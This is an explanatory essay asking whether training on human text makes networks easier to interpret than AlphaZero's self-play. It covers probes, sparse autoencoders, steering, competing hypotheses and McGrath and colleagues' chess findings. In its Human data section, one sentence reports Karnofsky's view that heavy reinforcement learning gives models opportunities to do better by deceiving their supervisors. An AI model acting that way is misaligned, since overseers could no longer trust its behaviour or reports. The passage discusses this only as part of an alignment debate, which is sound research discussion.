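# Human concepts in AlphaZero and in language models: does training on human text make a network easier to read?

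## AlphaZero, language models and what it means to read a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the activations stand for. Interpretability researchers try to understand how the network works by relating its activations to concepts that people already have, such as a part of speech, a snowy mountain or an exposed king.

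McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, list several earlier successes in reading networks, including the discovery of single neurons in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow, and of information about syntax in language models. But all these networks had learned from data that people made, and people had also picked the classifiers' categories. They suggest that the networks may have been readable only for that reason. To find out, they needed a network that performs very well without any such data. They chose AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learns chess by playing against itself and, with the help of search, plays at a superhuman level.

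Researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which shows that a network can acquire such concepts without human data. This leaves open whether training on human text makes a network's internals easier to read than self-play does. The answer is a matter of degree and depends on how the two kinds of network learn and on what "easier to read" means.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a system with two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position as a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. Most of the grids mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions, and the rest hold information such as castling rights and move counters. The network outputs a list of probabilities **p** over 4,672 possible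 moves and a single number v, the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. In training, it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. At every step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line. The share of visits that each candidate move receives across all the simulations gives a second list of probabilities, **π**. Because **π** comes from looking ahead, it is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities, **p**.

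In self-play AlphaZero picks the moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes the network's parameters θ so as to lower the loss

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats. Training for chess took 44 million games and nine hours on DeepMind's hardware. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading conventional engine and lost none.

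AlphaZero trains on no human games, so "no human data" is accurate. "No human input" would be too strong, because people supplied the rules, the encoding of boards and moves, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, and a few settings. For instance, the amount of random exploration depends on the typical number of legal moves.

### How a language model learns

A language model is trained on text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes a sequence of tokens and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at each point is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token the writer actually used. For example, if the text reads "the king is in check" and the network, given the first four words, gives "check" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the probability were 0.5,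 the loss would be about 0.69. Pretraining lowers this loss over an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. Many now add outcome training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct result whatever internal steps led to it. A finished chatbot is therefore a product of both human text and later training, and strictly speaking only the pretrained model comes from human text alone.

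AlphaZero and language models are trained in similar ways. Both networks output probabilities over a fixed list of options, and training moves those probabilities towards a target. AlphaZero's target comes from its own search and game results, while a language model's comes from what a person wrote next.

AlphaZero and language models also differ in many other ways. Chess has 64 squares and a short list of rules, whereas text can be about anything. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, while language models are transformers, in which the activations at one token can draw directly on those at any earlier token. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has twenty blocks of two convolutions each, with 256 filters, or roughly 24 million weights in its main body. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language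 model by current standards, has about nine billion parameters. The outputs of a language model are also easier to interpret. If a unit raises the probability of the word "Paris", the word itself suggests part of a label, whereas if a unit raises the probability of moving a knight to e5, one still has to work out what the move is for. If features in language models turn out to be easier to name, any of these differences could be the reason, and comparing one AlphaZero network with one language model can't separate them.

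### Some chess terms

Material is the total value of a side's pieces, usually counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Mobility is the number of squares the pieces attack. King safety depends on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its own pawns shelter it.

Elo ratings measure playing strength. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)). Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

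Stockfish 8, the conventional engine that AlphaZero beat, scores a position as a weighted sum of features that programmers wrote by hand, including the three above. It combines this score with a search of about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand, according to Silver and colleagues. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's features as ready-made definitions of human chess concepts and added 116 definitions of their own. "King safety" in their study is therefore whatever Stockfish's code computes, and they point out that any individual grandmaster might assess it differently.

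### Linear probes and r-squared

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. For this purpose McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as a function c that gives a number for each position. It might be 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or it might be a mobility score. A linear probe estimates c from the activations a₁ to aₙ of one layer by a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias:

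g(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If a probe has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, its estimate for a position with activations 3 and 1 is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. For yes-or-no concepts, another function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher computes the concept's value and the activations for many positions, then chooses the weights and bias that make the squared errors small, without changing the network. AlphaZero's layers have 16,384 activations each, so McGrath and colleagues also penalised the total size of the weights. This drives most of the weights to zero and makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample.

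The score comes from positions that played no part in the fitting. For concepts with a range of values it is the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Take four positions with true mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, for which the probe's estimates are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 20, and r² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one falls below 0. For yes-or-no concepts McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy in the same spirit, so that coin-flipping scores 0 and 90 per cent correct scores 0.8.

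A high probe score means little without a baseline. A probe can recover the number of pieces on the board from the raw input, or from a network with random weights, because the input already marks every piece. A layer can't add information about the position, but it can put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. A higher score than on the input and the untrained network is evidence that it did. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used another control in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, where they probed an AlphaZero-style network for the board game Hex. They moved every cell to a random place, using the same rearrangement for all boards, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns that matter in the game. They credited to the concept the accuracy that a probe lost on the scrambled boards.

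Even a well-controlled probe may detect something that correlates with the concept instead of the concept itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from language, where a probe for grammatical category can succeed by recognising particular words, since most words usually belong to one category.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

With a probe, somebody has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, from a large dictionary that it learns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual form. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list of feature values f that is often longer than x, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the dictionary directions in proportion to f. One common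 loss has two terms:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the sizes of the feature values, so every active feature adds to the loss. Suppose x = (3, 4.1), λ = 0.1, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two directions with values 3 and 4.1 rebuilds x exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Using only the third, with a value of 5, gives (3, 4), which is slightly off, but the loss is lower, at 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Many recent versions drop the second term and instead keep only the K largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

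The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers look at the inputs on which its value is high, or have a language model compare those inputs with others and propose what the high-value inputs have in common. They can then test the description by having a language model mark which new texts fit it and checking how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. Early work on a small language model produced features with descriptions such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

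Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a sparse middle layer, but it uses the activations at one layer to approximate the output of a later layer rather than to reconstruct those same activations. Because it approximates a step of the computation, it can help show how one feature leads to another. Neither tool is exact, and whatever the reconstruction leaves out remains unexplained.

### Steering

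Steering tests whether a direction affects what the network does. The researcher changes the activation vector x partway through a run, and the remaining layers compute from the changed vector. To add a concept with direction v, the researcher replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove it, when v has length 1, the researcher replaces x with x − (x · v)v. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). Adding v at strength 5 gives (8, 4). For removal, x · v is 3, so the result is (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v.

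The best-known demonstration is an Anthropic chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer after researchers turned up the matching feature. But steering has a mixed record as a way of controlling a model. Peng and colleagues report a large evaluation in which prompting and further training both did better than steering with sparse autoencoder features.

Changing the activations may also push the network into states that no real input would produce, and the later layers may then compute nonsense, as McGrath and colleagues warn. Changing the input instead is difficult because one feature can't always be changed alone. In their chess example, a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety would also put the king in check.

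### Five measures of readability

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, notes that researchers variously take a good probe score to show the quality of a representation, the readability of the information in it, or how easily one can extract that information. It is safer to distinguish five claims.

A concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the network's activations. That a concept is decodable is the easiest claim to test at scale, but the test only covers concepts that somebody has already defined.

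A network is *describable* to the extent that people can put into words the units found without labels, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Because the concepts come from the analysis, some may be surprising. But people may also accept descriptions that fit poorly, so it matters whether anyone has tested the descriptions on new inputs.

The *causal* measure requires that changing a unit changes the network's behaviour in the way the description predicts. Decodability does not guarantee this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a label Z is 0 or 1, the network's last internal state equals Z, and its scores for the two possible answers are 0 and Z − 2. A probe on the state is right every time,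 but the second score is always negative, so the network gives the first answer whatever the label. Lovering and colleagues tested behaviour using Hex boards on which the program loses unless it makes the moves that a given concept calls for. Passing such a test shows that the program can play as the concept requires, but does not tie that ability to the activations that the probe found. They say that they did not run the experiment that would.

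*Coverage* is the share of the network's computation that the explanation accounts for. A study can present a dozen convincing features without explaining most of the network. McGrath and colleagues used an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to break AlphaZero's activations down into 36 factors per block. They could interpret some of these factors, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

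Finally, a concept is *teachable* if people can learn it from the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human play seems to lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They first checked that another AI system could learn each concept, which is a useful filter, but a concept is teachable only if people can learn it too. Unlike a probe score, this measure can count in favour of a network whose concepts are new to everyone.

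The measures can give very different results for the same concept, as they do for imbalance, one of Stockfish's features. Imbalance compares the two sides' pieces type by type and, for instance, rewards a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that a probe can recover information about imbalance from the early layers of the trained network, so AlphaZero has the concept on the first measure. But when they predicted the network's value output from six Stockfish concepts together, imbalance got a weight of about zero, and a probe could no longer recover it from the last layer before the outputs. AlphaZero therefore doesn't seem to base its judgement of a position directly on imbalance, although only steering could test this directly, and nobody in the study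 changed the activations. Imbalance may still serve as an intermediate step towards something else, which is how McGrath and colleagues interpreted the drop in probe accuracy in the later layers.

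## Four explanations of why a network might be readable

McGrath and colleagues mention that people may have been able to read earlier networks because those networks were relatively simple and none outperformed people, as well as because they learned from human-made data. Other researchers have proposed further reasons. There are four main explanations: the network learned from people (human data), the subject favours certain concepts (convergence), the training examples were varied enough (diversity), and the network is about as capable as a person (strength). Someone can hold several of these views at once. Chris Olah, a well-known interpretability researcher, has contributed to work behind three of them.

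### Human data

A model that predicts human writing well has to represent what the writers had in mind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David wants and what the author plans for them. Similarly, it needs a representation of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and of the participants to continue a forum discussion.

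Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas. They argue that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and leaves the model's concepts largely unchanged. They point out that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the same model after this training. They are unsure how complete their account is. Anthropic researchers offer a similar explanation for the representations of emotions they found in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that training pushes models to act like human-like characters, so the models may develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

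Some people working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, welcomed the rise of text-trained models partly for this reason. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, wrote that the most capable models of the time came from "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He thought this was good because such models develop many human-like concepts, and because so little reinforcement learning gives them few opportunities to do better by deceiving their supervisors. He also guessed that the situation would get worse. Jan Leike (2022), then working on alignment at OpenAI, also gave the direction AI had taken as one reason for his optimism.

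These arguments are about alignment, and extending them to readability takes a further step. A model might have the concept of a broken promise, which would help anyone training it to keep promises, but store that concept in a form that no researcher can find.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a language model has to model the thoughts behind a text, but he denies that it will therefore think as people do, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 101 and 103 and multiplies them to get 10,403. A model that has seen only 10,403 must factor it to predict what comes next, and with large primes this becomes infeasible. Similarly, a writer simply makes mistakes, but the model has to model the writer well enough to predict which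 ones. People can also spend hours or days on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Because this task is different from being a human, and harder, Yudkowsky would be surprised if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that a conclusion about thinking differently depends on whether the tasks differ, not on which is harder. The same commenter doubted that "harder" means much without a standard for how well each task has to be done, since people too could always get better at what they do. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that next-token prediction describes a system's job, not how it thinks. At that level of description, people are predictors of their next sensations. If Alexander is right, we can't tell from the training task alone whether a language model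 thinks like a person.

Yudkowsky and the people he is answering may both be right, because their claims concern different measures of readability. A network could represent that a writer is angry in a form that a probe can decode and people can describe, but work this out in a way that no person would. Marks and colleagues note that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires an understanding of long multiplication. Here too, the network may write out the steps of the school method but compute each digit differently. A network with human concepts and non-human methods would do well on the decodable and describable measures but could do badly on coverage.

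The human-data argument also doesn't distinguish human text from training by prediction, although researchers can study the two separately. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who uses the word "simulator" for any model trained to predict its data, whether language, code, pixels or game states. A network that predicts the moves in human chess games learns from human thinking without any language. A network that predicts DNA sequences learns in much the same way as a language model, but from data that no person wrote.

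### Convergence

Perhaps people and networks arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are useful for the task. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, so it helps any player to keep track of how exposed the kings are. On this view, it makes little difference whether the player learned from books or from self-play.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a general version of this idea. Most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away from it, and a short summary captures the details that do. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but we can predict how hard it pushes on a piston from little more than its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. According to the hypothesis, everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and very different learners will find roughly the same ones.

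In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) make the related proposal that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text, because all the data comes from the same world. To compare two networks, they find the inputs that each network places closest to a given input and measure how much the two lists overlap. If each list has ten entries and four appear on both, the overlap is 0.4. Even a perfect overlap wouldn't make either network readable, because both could represent the inputs differently from the way people do.

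McGrath and colleagues ask a similar question about chess, namely whether understanding of the game develops in a natural order or one left to chance. They analysed a second training run of AlphaZero and found that concepts developed very consistently across the two runs. This is some evidence for convergence, but both runs were of AlphaZero, and a different kind of learner might have developed differently. The evidence in a footnote to Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, has the same limitation. Olah's team noticed that many image networks recognise dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two, but all of these networks were convolutional.

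In *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023), Beren Millidge asked how far the hypothesis holds in language models. He also asked where a model's representation of human values differs from people's actual values, especially in unusual situations. A network could share people's concepts in ordinary cases but differ in the cases that researchers worry about.

Chess may be an unusually favourable case for convergence. People invented the game and have studied it for centuries, so they have had time to find the concepts that help in playing it. In a field where people have made less progress, a network might find concepts that are just as natural but that nobody has named yet. Even if learners do converge in the long run, that network could still be hard to describe today.

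### Diversity

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. Software generates every level at random. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to play the game by reinforcement learning, with the coin as the only reward. Like AlphaZero's network, it outputs a probability for each available action and a value, which here estimates the chance of completing the level.

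To find features without labels, Hilton and colleagues took a few thousand frames of play and calculated how much each activation in a layer raised or lowered the value. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to group these contributions into a few directions. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they could match directions to objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

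They also tested whether the network used these directions. They edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw direction, which is a permanent form of steering by removal. The network then failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 per cent, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. The direction passes the causal test. But when they left the weights unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the network failed 32.2 per cent of levels that way. The edited network must have had another way to detect buzzsaws, so the feature's coverage is incomplete.

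Readable features were much harder to find in the other layers. Hilton and colleagues noticed that the third layer deals with the positions of objects, which the level generator varies. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to hold memorised arrangements of colour. The game's rules are few and simple, and the later layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways hard to decipher.

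From this they formed the diversity hypothesis, which ties readability to variety in the training data. If the data vary enough at some level of abstraction, the network will usually develop readable features at that level, and otherwise it usually won't. A network that sees few examples can memorise them, but if the examples keep changing, it needs features that also work on new ones. Hilton and colleagues expect people to be able to interpret a feature only if it generalises in this way. They acknowledge that variety isn't strictly sufficient, since a feature also has to be useful for the task.

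To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size. Two researchers independently judged whether each feature that the method found consistently picked out the same objects, and whether its effect on the value made sense. A background object, for instance, shouldn't affect the value. The results below are averaged over the networks and the raters.

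| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of the levels it had trained on, so the ones with small training sets had learned those levels but not how to play the game in general. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of a level, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

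The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Nobody told the raters how many levels a network had seen, but they could partly guess from how smoothly the value rose during play. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which introduces some bias. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

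In another experiment, they tried to make the game look more varied by randomly generating its graphics and adding noise to the images. They then searched for the image that a chosen unit responds to most strongly. This technique often produces recognisable patterns in photograph classifiers, but in CoinRun it still gave only featureless clouds of colour. They suggest that variety may help only where the task forces the network to deal with it, and a network can play CoinRun using very simple visual shortcuts.

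No human player supplied any training data, so the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that readable features require human demonstrations. But the people who designed the game drew coins, enemies and buzzsaws as separate things, so a network that learns to tell them apart will look readable to people. Varied data from a world that nobody designed might not make a network readable.

If the hypothesis carries over to language models, they should be readable because text varies so much in subject and style, and it would not matter that people wrote it. A self-play chess program also trains on a vast number of positions, but the six types of piece and the rules never change.

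### Strength

In Hubinger's post, which gives his understanding of Olah's views, readability depends on how capable a model is. Olah's graph starts with very simple models such as linear regression, which are highly readable because anyone can inspect the single weight on each input. Readability drops for somewhat more capable models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts required and so rely on confused approximations. As capacity grows, the concepts become clearer and readability rises until the model is roughly as capable as a person. Past that point, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien, and readability falls.

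Olah based the rising part of the curve on his experience with image classifiers. He had found InceptionV1, for example, easier to read than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Both were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the data can't explain the difference. However, the networks differ in design as well as accuracy.

The fall in readability beyond human level was a guess. In the comments on the post, Olah called Hubinger's account pretty accurate, but when a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, would sit on the curve, he said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from ordinary image classifiers. He expected readability to decline because the concepts, though extremely useful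 once learned, would take more and more work to learn. A network on that part of the curve might be hard to describe even though people could still learn its concepts. Hubinger suspected that readability falls only for unaided humans, and that with enough help from AI it might keep rising or at least level off.

Daniel Filan, in a later review on the same page, wasn't convinced that the evidence supports even the rising part. Image classifiers appear to use nearly human concepts, but when researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a unit, they often get something bizarre, which suggests that they don't know what the unit represents. He also argued that a system can use simple concepts and still be hard to read. Humans easily understand human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists have trouble recovering them from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Go players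 had by then learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of strong programs, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge gained by looking inside the networks.

It is also unclear what counts as human level. AlphaZero is superhuman when it searches, but Olah's conjecture is about the concepts in the network, which is only one part of the system. A language model may write worse than a good novelist even though it is trained on a prediction task that, if Yudkowsky is right, goes far beyond what any person can do. Strength also doesn't have to come from concepts. Chess endgame databases store the result of every position with only a few pieces left, and a program that looks up its moves there plays those positions perfectly, including some moves that nobody can explain except by saying that they work.

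### What the explanations predict

The four explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model because all of them fit. People wrote its training text, which is highly varied and describes a world that readers know, and the model is close to human level at many tasks. Comparing other networks can separate the explanations better. If a chess network trained on human moves were easier to read than a self-play network of the same strength, the human data, rather than convergence, would explain the difference. If the features of a DNA model were as easy to describe as those of a language model, human authorship could hardly be necessary for readability.

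Outcome training is a harder case for the human-data view because it rewards results and adds no human text, so it might gradually replace what the model learned from people. But if it mostly selects among existing concepts, as Marks and colleagues believe about later training in general, readability should change little.

None of these researchers made predictions for all five kinds of network, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments. "Readable" here means that people could describe the network's features.

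| Network | Human data | Convergence | Diversity | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play chess network | Less readable than one trained on human moves | Readable wherever people have found the concepts that chess rewards | Readable for arrangements of pieces, which vary a great deal | More readable as it approaches human level, less so beyond it |
| Chess network trained on human moves | More readable than a self-play network of equal strength | About as readable as a self-play network of equal strength | Depends on how varied the games are, not on who played them | Near the peak if it plays about as well as people |
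| DNA model | Hard to read, since no person wrote the data | Readable where biologists have already found the same structure | Readable if the sequences come from many different organisms | Hard to place, because people can't read DNA unaided |
| Language model | The most readable of the five | Readable where the text describes things people understand | Readable, because text varies at many levels | More readable with size, up to human level |
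| Language model after outcome training | Less readable if the reward replaces what text taught it, otherwise little changed | Little changed while the tasks concern the same world | Less readable if the tasks are narrow | Less readable if training takes it well past human level |

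## Human chess concepts found in AlphaZero

To test the human-data explanation, McGrath and colleagues trained probes for well over a hundred concepts in AlphaZero's network. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, studied how AlphaZero's play changed as it learned. The probes failed for some concepts, but the results are strong evidence that many human concepts can be decoded from a self-taught network. The evidence that AlphaZero uses those concepts is much weaker.

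### The design

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero by self-play for a million steps, saving copies of the network at different points in training. Each step adjusted the network's parameters on 4,096 positions from recent games. They used human games only to measure what the network had learned, by running the saved copies on positions from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They drew 100,000 games from it at random, computed the concepts for every position and discarded duplicates.

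For a concept with a range of values, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. For a yes-or-no concept, they chose positions so that half were examples of it, because otherwise a probe could look accurate on a rare concept by always predicting no. Some concepts are so rare that they used fewer positions, though never fewer than about 50,000.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved copy of the network, which gives each concept a grid of scores by training time and depth in the network. The usual baselines are the scores at layer zero, which is the raw input, and at step zero, which is the untrained network. As a further control, the researchers fitted probes to random labels. These scored zero everywhere, so the real probes weren't succeeding just because 16,384 activations let them fit anything.

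### What the probes could predict

McGrath and colleagues report that after 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer or later could predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half what it would be if the probe always guessed the average. The probe's success is the least surprising of their results, because AlphaZero's network learns to forecast who will win and Stockfish's total score estimates much the same thing. Two strong evaluators should agree on most positions whatever concepts they use.

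Narrower concepts are better evidence, because a forecast of the game's result doesn't already contain them. The researchers probed for concepts such as whether the player to move is in check, can capture the enemy queen or has a pawn pinned to the king (unable to move because the king would then be open to capture). In many of the grids, the scores stay low throughout the network until about step 32,000 and then rise quickly. From then on, they increase with depth through roughly the first ten layers and then level off. The second training run showed the same pattern.

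For one concept, the mate threat, probe accuracy keeps rising through the whole network instead of levelling off. A mate threat means that the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Because this depends on a move that hasn't been played yet, McGrath and colleagues suggest that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded" in the network itself, without the search. But the network might instead recognise common mating patterns without working through the move, and a probe score can't distinguish the two.

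The researchers found a further hint of look-ahead in the positions where the probe did worst. They examined the most extreme 0.05 per cent of errors made by the tenth-layer probe for Stockfish's total score in the fully trained network. In twelve of these positions the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. A count of the pieces puts White nine points behind, although the material will be level again one move later. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore the recapture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the network's activations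 reflected the state of these games better than the formula the probe was meant to match.

### Concepts and the value output

To measure how much a concept matters to the network, *Beyond Decodability* proposes turning the probe round: one predicts the activations from a set of concepts and compares what each concept contributes. McGrath and colleagues did something similar with the network's value output v, its forecast of the result. They fitted the model

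v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

where the c's are human concepts and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the simplest version the concepts are the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight, with b at 0, a player who was a knight up and a pawn down would get a forecast of tanh(0.4), or about 0.38. What matters is the ratio of the weights, which in this example makes a knight worth three pawns. In the real network, the ratios approach the values that beginners learn after about 128,000 training steps.

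Another version of the analysis uses six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights are comparable. At the start of training, no weight differs reliably from zero. The weights for material and space (control of squares in the centre) are the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps but stay small until about 32,000 steps, when the probe scores also rise sharply. The researchers repeated the analysis over three training runs.

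Kramnik came to similar conclusions before seeing the other results, by comparing games between copies of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The 32,000-step copy won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step copy, which in his judgement evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. He thought the 64,000-step copy beat the 32,000-step copy mainly because it assessed king safety better in unbalanced positions, and that the 128,000-step copy was even better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

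The match is encouraging because a human expert and a regression have different weaknesses. But both describe AlphaZero from the outside. A concept can receive weight in the regression because it correlates with something else the network computes, just as a side with more pieces usually has more moves. The regression can also assign weight only to the concepts included in it.

### Openings and human history

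McGrath and colleagues also asked whether AlphaZero rediscovered chess in the order in which people did. For this they compared its first moves with five centuries of recorded games, using entropy to measure how widely the choices are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, and if all are equally likely the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. An untrained AlphaZero starts there and by the end of training has narrowed down to 2.86 bits, about as much variety as seven equally likely moves. Human players went the other way. In games from 1400 to 1800 nearly everybody moved the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 1.87 bits in top-level play, the equivalent of between three and four equally likely moves.

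The researchers don't know why the paths differ. They point out that the historical record consists mostly of games by fairly strong players who shared a body of theory, whereas AlphaZero's record includes games from when it was a beginner. A person's first games might be as scattered as AlphaZero's.

AlphaZero's openings changed abruptly during training. For the first 25,000 steps, the network's move probabilities stayed roughly uniform. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability it gave four popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Material and mobility start to predict its value output at about the same time, and the researchers suggest that the network needed those concepts before it could recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it.

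Separate training runs agreed about concepts but could disagree about moves. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and heavily studied opening, Black has two main third moves that many players consider equally good. One is the Berlin defence, a knight move that Kramnik made popular at the highest level, and the other is a small pawn move, a6. Four runs of AlphaZero gave them these probabilities:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
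|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Berlin defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one move, and chance seems to determine which. This is consistent with the convergence view, because if two moves are equally good, nothing in the game favours either. But networks with similar concepts may still play differently.

### Missing and fading concepts

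McGrath and colleagues found that probes for several pawn concepts scored close to zero. This shows only that no layer put these concepts into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, so AlphaZero may still have information about them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from a language model more accurately than comparable linear probes. One could therefore try a more flexible probe on the pawn concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the information.

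Other concepts appear and then fade. Probes for Stockfish's threats score improve for much of training, then get worse as AlphaZero grows stronger. After about 100,000 steps, the material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Imbalance also fades before the last layer.

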